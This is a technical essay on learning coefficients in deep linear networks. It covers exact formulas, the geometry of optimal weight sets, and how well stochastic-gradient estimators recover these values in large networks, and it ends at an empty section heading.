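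The chain of single units shows what is going on, because its volumes have an exact formula. If every weight is uniform between −1 and 1, the share of weight settings whose product is below x in absolute value is

x · [1 + u + u²/2! + … + u^(L−1)/(L − 1)!], where u = log(1/x).

For x = 0.01, this share is 1% with one layer, 5.6% with two, 51% with five and 98% with ten, while λ is 1/2 in every case. So depth can make a function much more common among the weight settings without changing λ. Unlike λ, the share also depends on the range of the weights. If the weights run from −2 to 2, the share with ten layers is only 29%.

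### Does this explain why deep networks work?

Aoyagi's 2025 paper concludes that Bayesian learning becomes more accurate as layers are added, and gives this as one theoretical reason why deep linear networks are effective. In KAKEN's fiscal 2023 progress report *機械学習理論における特異空間の幾何学的構造とその応用*, Aoyagi gives the result as one reason why layered models in general perform well.

For Bayesian learning with a low-rank truth, the first conclusion is sound. Networks with one layer and five layers of width 10 can compute the same functions, and both have m = 1 when the true matrix is zero. With 10,000 observations, the leading term of the free energy is then 50 · log n = 461 for one layer and 30 · log n = 276 for five. The expected prediction error falls from about 0.005 to 0.003. Counting parameters would suggest the opposite, since the deeper network has five times as many.

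The benefit depends on the true map, though. It is a tenth or less at true rank 5 and disappears at full rank. Multiplying random matrices produces low-rank and nearly low-rank products more often than drawing a single random matrix, so a deep network amounts to a prior that favours such maps and assigns less probability to others. Depth therefore explains good performance only where the maps to be learned have low rank, and we can't work out from the theorem how often they do. In response to a criticism by Skalse, Lau and colleagues similarly note that a preference for low λ doesn't by itself explain why neural networks favour simple functions, because λ measures a function's complexity for one particular model.

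Adding layers also lowers λ less than using a single hidden layer whose width equals the true rank r. At true rank 5, a 10-5-10 network has λ = 37.5, while no number of layers of width 10 brings λ below 45. For every linear network, λ is at least r(d_0 + d_L − r)/2, and a single hidden layer of width r reaches this bound, so depth is useful mainly when the statistician doesn't know r.

These results don't carry over directly to gradient descent. Maximum likelihood depends only on which functions a network can compute, so with enough data, training that reaches the lowest possible loss ends with the same matrix whether the network has one layer or twenty. For large n, the expected error of that matrix is about 50/n, compared with 27.5/n for Bayesian prediction with ten layers and a true matrix of zero.

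Depth does affect how gradient descent gets there. Shimizu and Aoyagi, in *Singular Value Decomposition and Gradient Descent in Linear Multi-Layer Neural Networks*, note that single-layer and multilayer linear networks learn differently and reach distinct solutions. A chain of single units with equal positive weights shows one way this can happen. If the product is p and the target is t, very small gradient steps change the product at a rate proportional to

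L · p^(2 − 2/L) · (t − p).

With one layer the rate is t − p. With two layers it has an extra factor of p, so a product that starts near zero grows slowly at first. Weak directions in a larger network can therefore still be close to zero when training stops. This may help if they are mostly noise, as early stopping did in Fukumizu's experiments. But the effect depends on the starting weights and the length of training, which don't affect λ. Lau and colleagues nevertheless suspect that λ also influences which solutions stochastic gradient descent tends to find.

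### Double descent

Aoyagi also claims that the exact values help to explain double descent, in which the error on new data falls, rises to a peak and falls again as the model grows or training continues. The 2025 paper describes double descent as a simultaneous fall in training error and generalization error, which leaves out the peak. According to KAKEN, Aoyagi considers a theoretical proof of double descent now possible.

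By the theorem, λ falls with depth and then levels off when the other widths are fixed. As a hidden layer widens, λ rises and then levels off. Neither curve has a peak followed by a second descent. We could produce something similar by first widening a two-layer network beyond the true rank and then adding layers. With ten inputs, ten outputs and true rank 5, λ would rise from 37.5 at hidden width 5 to 47 at width 10, then fall to 45 with five layers. The fall would reverse only a small part of the increase.

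Ordinary linear regression is a harder case for the claim, because it shows double descent without any hidden layers. Suppose there are 100 observations, p uncorrelated Gaussian inputs of variance 1, one output with noise of variance 1, and a true map of zero. Gradient descent from zero finds the smallest set of weights that minimizes the training loss. Its expected squared error on the mean output is p/(99 − p) when p is below 99, and 100/(p − 101) when p is above 101. The error is about 1.0 for 50 inputs, 10 for 90 inputs and 11 for 110 inputs, then falls to 1.0 for 200 inputs and 0.11 for 1,000. However, λ increases steadily as p/2. The error peaks when p is close to the number of observations, whereas λ describes a fixed network as the number of observations goes to infinity.

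λ also contains no information about learning speed, which affects double descent during training. *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026) reviews analyses of linear models by Pezeshki and colleagues and by Stephenson and colleagues. Both groups trace the effect to differences in how fast a model learns different features, and Stephenson and colleagues find that label noise also plays a part.

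### ReLU and softmax networks

Most practical networks use nonlinear units, most commonly the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Some evidence suggests that surplus layers do little harm in these networks too. *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases* (2023) proves that the free energy stays bounded when a network has more layers than it needs to represent the true function. This is plausible because a surplus ReLU layer can copy nonnegative values. However, an upper bound does not show that extra layers reduce the error, which they can do in linear networks.

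In the fiscal 2023 report, Aoyagi wrote that nobody knew how the kink in the ReLU function would affect λ. The 2025 paper answers this for networks with one hidden layer, which Aoyagi calls three-layer networks because the count includes the input and output. Aoyagi divides the inputs into regions according to which hidden units are on, so the network is linear in its inputs within each region. Aoyagi then removes units that are off for every input and divides the rest into groups. Each group contributes the λ of a two-layer linear network with one extra input for the bias. The learning coefficients of the groups add, and their multiplicities follow the usual rule for sums.

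Suppose a network has five inputs, four hidden units and two outputs, and the true function needs all four units, each with a different activation boundary. Each unit forms its own group, equivalent to a linear network with widths 6, 1 and 2 and true rank 1. Its λ is (6 + 2 − 1)/2 = 3.5, so the total is 14, compared with 16 for half the parameter count. The difference is 1/2 per unit, because multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the function unchanged.

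The reduction can fail when several units in a group switch on at the same point, because Aoyagi's argument treats the regions as fixed, but their boundaries move when the weights change. For example, suppose the true function has one input and one output, and is zero up to some point and then rises with a constant slope. Two hidden units with positive outgoing weights can produce it together if both switch on at that point. As a single linear block, with widths 2, 2 and 1 and true rank 1, they would have λ = 1. If the two switching points move apart by a small distance z while the function stays correct on either side, the output between them is wrong by an amount proportional to z, so K grows as z³. This direction adds 1/3, which makes the local value 4/3 instead of 1. The linear formula therefore seems to require that units in the same group do not share a boundary that runs through the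 data.

The 2025 paper also says that the benefit of depth extends to ReLU networks, but its theorem covers only one hidden layer, so it can't show how λ changes with depth. Exact values of λ remain hard to obtain even for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026), which cites both of Aoyagi's recent papers, gives upper bounds for networks with one hidden layer.

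Aoyagi also extends the results to networks that end in a softmax function, which turns the outputs into probabilities. Adding the same number to every output leaves these probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between outputs matter. For a linear network, the same formula therefore applies with one fewer output and with the rank of the true map from inputs to output differences. In the width-10 example with a true map of zero, λ falls from 50 to 45 with one layer and from 27.5 to 27 with ten layers.

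Aoyagi's softmax model adds Gaussian noise to the probabilities, while most classifiers use the probabilities to predict a label directly. λ and m are the same in both cases as long as the weights and inputs are bounded. No probability can then come arbitrarily close to zero, so the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two sets of probabilities lies between two positive multiples of their squared distance.

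## Why the value is half the codimension of the optimal set

For two matrices, λ is half the codimension of the optimal set, which is the smallest number of independent conditions that put the weights on that set. In November 2024, Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi computed this codimension for any number of layers, and half of it always equals Aoyagi's value of λ. Their calculation also shows where the active widths and the remainder in Aoyagi's formula come from.

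### Sorting the optima by rank

The rank pattern of a setting of the weights lists the rank of every product of consecutive matrices, including single matrices such as W_1 and W_2 and longer products such as W_2W_1. A change of basis in every layer, including the input and the output, leaves these ranks unchanged. Conversely, by a theorem that Pierre Gabriel published in 1972, any two settings with the same rank pattern are related by such a change of basis. The settings with a given pattern therefore form a single orbit, and there are only finitely many orbits because the widths limit the ranks. If two optima share a pattern, the change of basis between them alters the loss by at most a constant factor, so they have the same local λ and the same m.

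Each orbit contains an especially simple setting. In it, every matrix sends each unit either to one unit of the next layer or to zero, and never sends two units to the same place. Following the units from layer to layer gives a set of chains, each covering an interval of layers. The rank of W_j⋯W_(i+1), written r_(i,j), is the number of chains that cover both layer i and layer j. Conversely, the number of chains that run exactly from layer i to layer j is

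r_(i,j) − r_(i−1,j) − r_(i,j+1) + r_(i−1,j+1),

where r_(i,i) is the width d_i, and a rank that refers to a layer outside the network counts as zero. Algebraists call these interval counts a Kostant partition.

With widths 2, 2 and 2 and a true matrix of zero, an optimum is a pair of 2 × 2 matrices with W_2W_1 = 0, so no chain may run all the way from layer 0 to layer 2. Six patterns meet this requirement. In the table, "0–1" is a chain from the input to the hidden layer, and "2" is an output unit that receives nothing:

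| Rank of W_1 | Rank of W_2 | Chains | Codimension of the orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 | 8 |
| 1 | 0 | 0, 0–1, 1, 2, 2 | 5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1–2, 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0–1, 0–1, 2, 2 | 4 |
| 0 | 2 | 0, 0, 1–2, 1–2 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0, 0–1, 1–2, 2 | 3 |

The codimension is the number of pairs of chains in which one chain both starts and ends later than the other, with no layer skipped between them. Each such pair imposes one condition. When both matrices have rank 1, three pairs qualify, so the codimension is 3: 0 with 1–2, 0–1 with 2, and 0–1 with 1–2.

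The reason for this rule is easiest to see from the moves described in *The Hierarchy of Manifolds in a Stratification* (Shewchuk and Bhattacharya, 2026), which studies the same sets of weights. An arbitrarily small change to one weight matrix can rejoin such a pair into one longer chain and, if the two overlap, one shorter chain. For example, 0–1 and 1–2 become 0–2 and 1. Each pair gives an independent way to leave the orbit.

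Small changes can raise ranks but can't lower them, so an orbit lies on the edge of another only if none of its ranks is higher. Shewchuk and Bhattacharya prove the converse, that if none of its ranks is higher, the whole orbit lies on the edge of the other. Their result covers the optimal set of any true matrix, where each rank pattern picks out a smooth manifold that they call a stratum. The pieces of the optimal set thus correspond to the patterns in which no rank can rise without changing the rank of the product. For widths 2, 2 and 2, there are three such patterns: W_1 = 0 with W_2 invertible, W_2 = 0 with W_1 invertible, and both matrices of rank 1. The last gives the largest piece, with codimension 3, so λ = 3/2. Koncki and Rimányi (2025), in *The main reasons for matrices multiplying to zero*, call the largest pieces the "main reasons" for a zero product.

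If the true rank r is positive, r chains run from the input to the output. Removing them leaves a network with the spare widths and a true matrix of zero, plus r(d_0 + d_L − r) further conditions, just as splitting off the true rank does. We can therefore consider only the case where the true matrix is zero.

### Sharing out the lost directions

A deep network can have a huge number of rank patterns, but to find the largest pieces it is enough to solve Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi's whole-number problem, this time for unequal widths. Sort the widths so that t_0 ≤ t_1 ≤ … ≤ t_L, and suppose for now that the layers come in this order. As before, e_i is the number of directions that matrix W_i removes. After W_i, t_0 − e_1 − … − e_i directions survive, so each direction that W_i removes takes t_i − t_0 + e_1 + … + e_i conditions. The codimension is the smallest possible value of

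e_1(t_1 − t_0 + e_1) + e_2(t_2 − t_0 + e_1 + e_2) + … + e_L(t_L − t_0 + e_1 + … + e_L),

where the e_i are nonnegative whole numbers that add up to t_0. The number of choices that reach the minimum is the number of largest pieces.

For widths 2, 2 and 3 there are three choices:

| e_1 | e_2 | What happens | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | W_1 is zero | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | W_1 has rank 1 and W_2 removes its output | 1 + 3 = 4 |
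| 0 | 2 | W_2 is zero | 6 |

The optimal set has codimension 4, half of which is 2, and it has two largest pieces. The 2005 formula also gives λ = 2, with m = 2.

Completing the squares turns the sum into

½ · [(t_1 + e_1)² + … + (t_L + e_L)² − (t_0² + t_1² + … + t_L²)].

Only the first group of squares depends on the choice. Making it small is like pouring t_0 units of water over columns of heights t_1 to t_L. The water covers the lowest columns first and settles at a common level. If it covers ℓ columns, the level is (t_0 + … + t_ℓ)/ℓ, or T/ℓ in the notation of the 2024 formula. Columns above the water correspond to inactive layers, which is why a very wide layer has no effect on λ.

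Each column holds a whole number of directions, so the ℓ covered columns can't always have equal heights. If dividing T by ℓ leaves a remainder a, then a columns are one unit higher than the other ℓ − a. (If there is no remainder, a = ℓ and all are equal.) The squares of the covered columns' heights add up to T²/ℓ + a(ℓ − a)/ℓ. Subtracting t_0² + … + t_ℓ² gives the bracket in Aoyagi's formula. The codimension is half of the bracket, and λ is a quarter of the bracket.

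For example, take the network with widths 6, 4, 5 and 5 and a true matrix of zero. We pour 4 units over columns of heights 5, 5 and 6, which brings them to 7, 7 and 6 in some order. The squares of these heights add up to 134. Subtracting the sum of the squared widths, 16 + 25 + 25 + 36 = 102, and halving gives a codimension of 16. Half of that is λ = 8, as before.

Any a of the ℓ columns can get the extra unit, so the optimal set has "ℓ choose a" largest pieces, which is 3 in the example. With twenty layers of width 10 and a true matrix of zero, ten of the twenty matrices each lose one direction, so the optimal set has 184,756 largest pieces.

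These are pieces in the algebraic sense, and over the real numbers a single piece can have several disconnected parts, like the two branches of the hyperbola ab = t. Shewchuk and Bhattacharya (2024) give a larger example in *The Geometry of the Set of Equivalent Linear Neural Networks*. If every layer has width d and the true matrix is invertible, the optimal set is a smooth manifold with 2^(L−1) disconnected parts, one for each possible combination of signs of the layers' determinants. Its dimension is d²(L − 1), so its codimension is d² at every depth, which is why λ doesn't change with depth at full rank.

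### The order of the widths

The calculation began by sorting the widths, although the layers of a real network come in a fixed order. This is allowed because Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi prove that, for a true matrix of zero, neither the codimension nor the number of largest pieces depends on the order of the widths. They call this surprising because much else changes with the order. For example, a network with widths 2, 2 and 3 has 10 weights, and its optimal set has three pieces, of codimensions 4, 4 and 6. Reordering the widths to 2, 3 and 2 gives 12 weights and two pieces, both of codimension 4.

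Their proof uses a power series from algebraic topology, which also has a more elementary meaning in terms of counting. If the weights are whole numbers modulo a large prime p, there are finitely many settings to count. Each condition on the weights holds for about one setting in p, so if the optimal set has k largest pieces of codimension C, the share of settings with a zero product is about k/p^C. If this share doesn't depend on the order, then neither do k and C.

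With widths 1, 1 and 2, the product is zero if the single first-layer weight is zero or both second-layer weights are. This has probability q + q² − q³, where q = 1/p. With widths 1, 2 and 1, the product is x_1y_1 + x_2y_2. Both x's are zero with probability q², and then the product is zero. Otherwise, it is zero with probability q. The total is q² + (1 − q²)q, which also equals q + q² − q³. With real weights, however, the first optimal set is a plane and a line in three dimensions, and the second is a single curved surface in four.

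The general argument is by induction on the narrowest width. The share of settings whose product has rank s equals the share with a zero product when every width is reduced by s, times a factor that doesn't depend on the order of the widths. By induction, the shares for s ≥ 1 don't depend on the order either. The shares add up to 1, so the same is true of the share for s = 0.

This proves that the numbers agree but doesn't identify the largest pieces when the widths go up and down. Koncki and Rimányi identify these pieces, relying on the earlier counts. They start from a narrowest layer, wherever it is in the network. Each direction in that layer must lose its connection either back to the input or forward to the output, and e_i now counts the directions whose connection breaks on reaching layer i. The number of conditions is the same sum of squares as before, with the other layers as columns,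 so it doesn't depend on the order of the widths.

For example, when the widths are 2, 3, 2 and 3, the codimension is 4 and the optimal set has three pieces of largest dimension. On two of them, W_2W_1 is already zero. In one of these W_1 has rank 1, and in the other W_1 has rank 2 and W_2 has rank 1. On the third piece, W_2W_1 has rank 1, which takes one condition, and W_3 maps its image to zero, which takes three more.

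When the true rank is positive, the codimension also depends on which widths are at the ends. For example, at true rank 1, it is 19 for widths 4, 6 and 5, in that order, and 21 for widths 6, 4 and 5.

### Exactly half

As with two layers, the codimension count alone gives only an upper bound on λ. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi get equality by translating Aoyagi's formula for λ into their notation and observing that it is half their formula for the codimension. The lower bound therefore depends on Aoyagi's resolution of singularities. The agreement is still a strong check, because the two calculations use quite different methods.

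Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi describe deep linear networks as "mildly singular" because λ is as large as the dimension of the optimal set allows. The one-parameter loss K = x⁴, by contrast, has a smaller λ. Its optimal set is a single point on a line, so half the codimension is 1/2, but K is below ε whenever |x| is below ε^(1/4), so λ is only 1/4. A loss can thus have a small λ because its optimal set has small codimension or because the loss is very flat near that set. In a deep linear network, the codimension alone determines λ. The loss is still very flat near some optima. For example, when the true matrix is zero, it grows only as the 2L-th power of the distance from the origin. But such points are too rare to lower λ further.

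Hitchcock and Hoogland warn that results from deep linear networks may not carry over to other networks. In other models, λ can be smaller than half the codimension, so deep linear networks don't show every kind of degeneracy that a learning machine can have.

The multiplicity m corresponds less closely to the geometry of the optimal set. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi, whose printed formula lacks Aoyagi's +1, write that they know of no simple relationship between m and the number of largest pieces. Restoring the +1 gives a partial relationship, since m = 1 exactly when there is one largest piece. When there are more, the two numbers can differ widely, as in the network with 184,756 largest pieces, where m is only 101.

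### The value at other optima

Aoyagi's formula gives λ at the optima where it is smallest. Trained weights may end up elsewhere on the optimal set, so anyone who estimates λ near them needs the local value. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi expect the same rule to hold at every optimum, with the local λ equal to half the codimension of the largest piece of the optimal set that passes through it.

Hitchcock and Hoogland state this as a theorem for networks in which all layers have the same width d. They look for all rank patterns whose ranks are at least as high as those of the optimum and can't rise any further. These patterns correspond to the pieces that pass through the optimum, and the piece with the smallest codimension gives the local λ. They find the patterns by solving a sequence of integer programs, each excluding the patterns already found. The number of patterns grows so quickly that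 this is feasible only for fairly small networks.

The theorem as printed omits a condition included in the paper's algorithm, that the rank of the full product must stay at r. Without this condition, the only rank pattern that can't rise further is the one with full rank everywhere, and every optimum would get the value r(2d − r)/2.

Hitchcock and Hoogland give no proof of the theorem. They attribute the rule to Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi, who proved a theorem only for the global λ and left the local values to future work. So the general rule is still a conjecture, but established results imply several important cases for any widths.

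On a piece of the largest dimension, the local λ is half the piece's codimension. The tube argument shows that it is at most this value, and it can't be smaller than the global λ, which is also half that codimension.

The rule also holds at a typical point of every smaller piece. Rejoining chains there always creates a new chain from input to output, which changes the product in proportion to the change in the weights. The loss is therefore quadratic in every direction that leaves the piece.

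For two layers, the local value is half the codimension of the optimal set at every optimum. Suppose the true matrix is zero, W_1 has rank a and W_2 has rank b. Splitting off both ranks leaves ad_2 + bd_0 − ab plain squares and a smaller network with widths d_0 − a, d_1 − a − b and d_2 − b, in which all weights are close to zero. The 2005 formula gives λ for the smaller network, and adding half the number of squares gives the local value.

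The remaining case is networks with three or more layers, at optima that lie only on smaller pieces of the optimal set and where some rank could still rise. Splitting off ranks there can leave several products that share factors, and Aoyagi's theorem doesn't cover that situation.

### Which optima have the smallest λ

The two-layer result gives every local value for widths 2, 2 and 3 and a true matrix of zero:

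| Rank of W_1 | Rank of W_2 | Directions in which the loss is quadratic | Codimension of the largest piece through the optimum | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

All optima on the two largest pieces have λ = 2, but m is 2 only where these pieces meet, which is where W_1 = 0 and W_2 has rank at most 1. Only the optima with W_2 = 0 and an invertible W_1 have a larger λ.

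Counting the directions in which the loss has curvature would not have revealed this, because there are none at the origin and up to four on the largest pieces, yet λ is 2 throughout.

A larger example from Shewchuk and Bhattacharya shows the same thing. For widths 4, 6 and 5 and true rank 1, the network has 54 weights, and its optimal set has 17 strata with dimensions from 11 to 35. They don't discuss learning coefficients, but the two-layer result gives them. The optimal set has three pieces, of dimensions 34, 35 and 34. The 12 strata in which W_1 has rank at most 3 and W_2 has rank at most 4 belong to the largest piece and have λ = (54 − 35)/2 = 19/2. The other five have λ = (54 − 34)/2 = 10. The smallest stratum, where both matrices have rank 1, has the same λ as a typical point of the largest piece, although the loss is quadratic in only 8 directions there, compared with 19 at the typical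 point.

At any depth, λ attains its minimum at the optima where every product of consecutive matrices has rank r, the lowest rank possible at an optimum. Hitchcock and Hoogland state this for equal widths, again without proof, but it follows in general from the hierarchy of strata. Shewchuk and Bhattacharya show that the stratum with this rank pattern lies in the closure of every other stratum. Every ball around one of its points therefore contains optima of every other pattern, together with smaller balls around them. The volume of nearly optimal weights can't shrink faster in the larger ball than in any of the smaller ones, so no other optimum has a smaller λ, and none with the same λ has a larger m.

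Hitchcock and Hoogland add that m is greater than 1 at these points. This is often true, but with equal widths, m = 1 whenever d − r is a multiple of the number of layers. For example, m = 1 at the origin of the network with widths 2, 2 and 2, where three pieces meet but only one has the largest dimension.

Shewchuk and Bhattacharya study the strata because they would like to move a network, without changing its function, away from weights that are critical points only because of how the layers encode the matrix. Gradient descent can slow down near such weights, and they speculate that rejoining chains into longer ones could make training easier. By the same volume argument, such a move can raise the local λ but can't lower it. If they are right, the optima from which training is easiest may differ from those near which the Bayesian posterior concentrates.

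## Deep linear networks as a test of stochastic-gradient estimates

Watanabe's 2012 experiment used networks with at most 72 weights. His Metropolis sampler computes the loss on the whole data set at every step, and because it estimates the global λ, it also has to find the best region of weights. Both tasks are impractical for a network with millions of weights. Researchers who study trained networks also want a different quantity, the local learning coefficient at the weights that training found.

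Lau, Murfet and Wei (2023), in *Quantifying Degeneracy in Singular Models via the Learning Coefficient*, proposed an estimator that starts from trained weights and uses only a small random batch of data at each step. At first they could check it against known values only in models with a few parameters, and they aimed to rank optima correctly rather than estimate λ accurately. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, then tested it on deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights. Lau and colleagues included these tests in the 2025 version of their paper.

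### Why the estimator needed known answers

An estimate of the learning coefficient for an image classifier or a language model can look stable and still be wrong. The estimate relies on samples from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which takes gradient steps on random batches and adds noise. Existing proofs that SGLD samples correctly assume certain conditions, and Hitchcock and Hoogland show that deep linear networks violate the usual ones. The proofs generally require that the gradient grow no faster than the distance from the optimum. The loss of a linear network with L layers is a polynomial of degree 2L in the weights, so with two or more layers its gradient grows faster than that.

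Without a theorem, researchers have to compare the estimates with exact values. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) adds that, without known values, it is hard to tell whether a sampling run has converged, and that tuning the sampler can take a lot of resources.

Lau and colleagues call deep linear networks "the most realistic setting where theoretical learning coefficients are available". Aoyagi's formula gives the coefficient in a few lines of arithmetic for a network of any size. The set of optimal parameters has crossings, whereas a regular model would only test whether the estimator returns half the parameter count. Ordinary training code also works on these networks, since omitting the nonlinearity doesn't change how software draws batches or computes gradients.

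Researchers can also vary the true rank, which changes λ but not the number of weights. With 20 layers of width 10, for example, λ nearly doubles as the true rank goes from 0 to full, so an estimator that only tracked the parameter count would fail this test.

### The estimator

The estimator is a local version of WBIC. Let w* be the trained weights and L_n(w) the average loss on n examples. The sampler aims to draw weights from the density proportional to

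exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)|w − w*|²), with β = 1/log n.

The first term is Watanabe's flattened likelihood. The second is a Gaussian pull of strength γ towards the starting point, which is meant to keep the samples nearby. The estimate is

estimated λ = nβ · (average of L_n(w) over the samples − L_n(w*)).

This estimator follows from the same relation as Watanabe's but needs only one temperature, because the sampler starts at an optimum w* whose loss L_n(w*) is known.

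At each step, SGLD draws a batch, computes its average loss L_B, and changes the weights by

(ε/2) · [γ(w* − w) − nβ∇L_B(w)] + noise,

where ε is the step size and the noise has variance ε in every weight. To save time, Lau and colleagues also average the batch losses instead of computing the loss on all the data.

A single direction shows what the estimate measures. Suppose that moving a distance u away from w* raises the loss by hu²/2, where h is the curvature. The sampled values of u then have variance 1/(nβh + γ), and the direction adds

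½ · nβh/(nβh + γ)

to the estimate. This is close to 1/2 for a clearly curved direction and zero for a flat one. At a smooth point of a linear network's optimal set, the sum is therefore about half the number of curved directions, which is λ. Where several pieces of the optimal set cross, the loss doesn't split into separate directions like this, so the sampler has to explore the crossing itself.

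### What goes wrong when a setting is off

Lau and colleagues consider the step size the most important setting. If it is too small, the samples don't spread out fully before the run ends, and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, the estimate is too high or the chain of samples diverges. In the single-direction example, finite steps multiply the contribution by 1/(1 − s/4), where s = ε(nβh + γ). The contribution is 11% too high at s = 0.4 and 33% too high at s = 1. When s is 4 or more, each step overshoots so far that the chain diverges.

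The steepest direction therefore limits the step size for the whole network. In deep linear networks, the curvature can also change quickly during sampling. For example, near the origin of a 20-layer network with a true matrix of zero, increasing every weight by 10% multiplies the curvature by about 37, so a chain that has been stable can diverge if it drifts away from the origin.

To detect steps that are too large, Lau and colleagues use a check from the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA). MALA proposes the same kind of step as SGLD but accepts it only with some probability, which corrects the error from taking finite steps. SGLD accepts every step, but one can still compute this acceptance probability periodically, for example on every twentieth step. Lau and colleagues recommend keeping its average between 0.9 and 0.95. Both papers advise increasing the step size when the average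 is below this range, which is backwards, because smaller steps bring the probability closer to 1.

The number of steps has to suit the step size. The loss starts at L_n(w*), rises as the samples spread out, and then levels off. In the single-direction example, this takes a few multiples of 1/s steps, so weakly curved directions take longest. The estimate should use only the losses after this point. Lau and colleagues warn that even a slow upward slope in the loss can mean a serious underestimate.

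If the pull is too weak, the samples may drift to a region with a lower loss than the starting point, which can make the estimate negative. *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* (Hoogland and van Wingerden, 2023) describes the same problem when the starting point isn't a local minimum. If the pull is too strong, directions with small but real curvature add too little to the estimate. With a million examples, nβ is about 72,000, so at γ = 100 a direction with curvature 0.0014 adds only 1/4 instead of 1/2. For chains that drift or diverge, Lau and colleagues recommend a γ between 1 and 10, smaller steps and a longer run.

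Batch size matters because small batches give noisy gradients. This noise adds to the noise that SGLD injects, so the samples spread too widely and the estimate is too high. The variance of the batch noise is proportional to ε² and that of the injected noise to ε, so smaller steps also reduce the problem.

### Tests with up to 100 million weights

Furman and Lau built networks at six scales, drawing each network's number of layers and widths at random from the ranges in the table. They filled each weight matrix with random normal entries and then, with probability 1/2, reduced its rank to a random whole number between zero and the maximum. The product of the matrices served as the true matrix, so the constructed weights were an optimum. They drew every input coordinate uniformly between −10 and 10 and computed the outputs without adding noise.

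| Approximate weights | Layers | Widths | Examples n | Step size ε | Steps | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2–5 | 5–50 | 100,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 99 |
| 10,000 | 2–10 | 5–100 | 100,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 2–10 | 50–500 | 1,000,000 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 50,000 | 100 |
| 1 million | 5–20 | 100–1,000 | 1,000,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 99 |
| 10 million | 2–20 | 500–2,000 | 1,000,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 93 |
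| 100 million | 2–40 | 500–3,000 | 1,000,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 54 |

All runs used batches of 500 and γ = 1, and only the last 10% of the steps counted towards the estimate. Each run took less than 15 minutes on one A100 graphics processor. (The papers give the entries a variance of 1. In networks this wide, the loss would then be so steep that nearly every chain with three or more layers would diverge at the listed step sizes, so the code presumably scaled the weights down.)

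Both papers report that the estimates match the exact values at every scale. They show the relative errors, (λ − estimate)/λ, only in plots and give no averages. The main plot uses logarithmic axes because λ varies by several orders of magnitude, and a 10% error is hard to see on such axes. The results are good evidence that the estimator gets λ roughly right in very large networks, but weaker evidence that it is accurate to within a few percent.

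Some chains diverged, and limited computing resources also reduced the number of runs. The papers don't separate the two causes, so the table doesn't give a failure rate. Furman and Lau tuned the step size once for each scale rather than for each network. As a result, the average acceptance probability varied between networks, with a tail of low values, which they take as a possible sign of instability. They warn that the estimates from those runs may be poor.

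The pull had almost no effect in the largest networks. In a flat direction, 50,000 steps of size 2 × 10⁻⁸ spread a weight by only about 0.03, while a pull of γ = 1 would allow a spread of about 1. The samples stayed local because the runs were short, so we can learn little from these experiments about how to choose γ.

The test is also easier than one on real data because the outputs have no noise. The loss on the sample therefore depends on the data only through the covariance matrix of the inputs. With a million examples and at most 3,000 inputs, the sample variance in every direction is within about 11% of its true value. This keeps the sample loss close to the expected loss, even though the largest networks have about 100 times as many weights as examples.

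### Starting from trained weights

In practice, nobody knows an exact optimum in advance, so Furman and Lau repeated the test with weights found by 50,000 steps of stochastic gradient descent, using a learning rate of 0.01 and momentum of 0.9. They report that the estimates remained accurate.

This second test also addressed a concern that Lau and colleagues had raised about using the same data both to train the network and to estimate λ. They saw no harm from it, but little harm was possible in this experiment. When the outputs have no noise and the inputs vary in every direction, the training loss is zero only if the network computes exactly the true matrix, so training can't overfit the sample the way it can with noisy data.

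### A local estimate against a global reference

The comparison is flawed for both starting points because the estimator measures the local λ at the starting weights, while Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest λ at any optimum. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that the formula is only a lower bound on the local value at a randomly generated optimum. Furman and Lau mentioned the difference and expected the two values to be close, but added that "we do not know that for certain".

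The two values can differ even in a small network. With widths 6, 4 and 5 and true rank 2, Aoyagi's formula gives λ = 12. The local value is also 12 if W_1 has full rank 4 and W_2 has rank 2, but it is 13 if W_1 has rank 2 and W_2 has rank 4. In the second case, W_2 determines W_1 completely, which imposes 24 conditions, and two more conditions ensure that W_2 can produce the outputs of the true matrix. A perfect estimate of the local value would then be 8% above the formula's value. Furman and Lau reduced the rank of randomly chosen matrices, which produces both kinds of optimum.

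The gap can be larger in deeper networks. Suppose five layers have width 10 and only one of the five matrices has reduced rank, which happens in about one in six networks drawn this way. The four invertible matrices then determine all 100 entries of the fifth, so the local λ is 50. The reference value is 45 at true rank 5 and 30 at true rank 0.

The gap between the local value and the reference is limited, though. If no matrix loses rank, the true rank equals the narrowest width, and every optimum has the same λ. When all the widths are equal, the local value is always less than twice the reference. The flaw therefore doesn't undermine the finding that the estimates have the right order of magnitude.

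Small differences between an estimate and the reference are hard to interpret. The correct local value can be higher than the reference but never lower, while a sampler that runs too briefly gives an estimate that is too low. These two effects can cancel, so an estimate that agrees closely with the reference may still be too low for its starting point.

### Following λ during training

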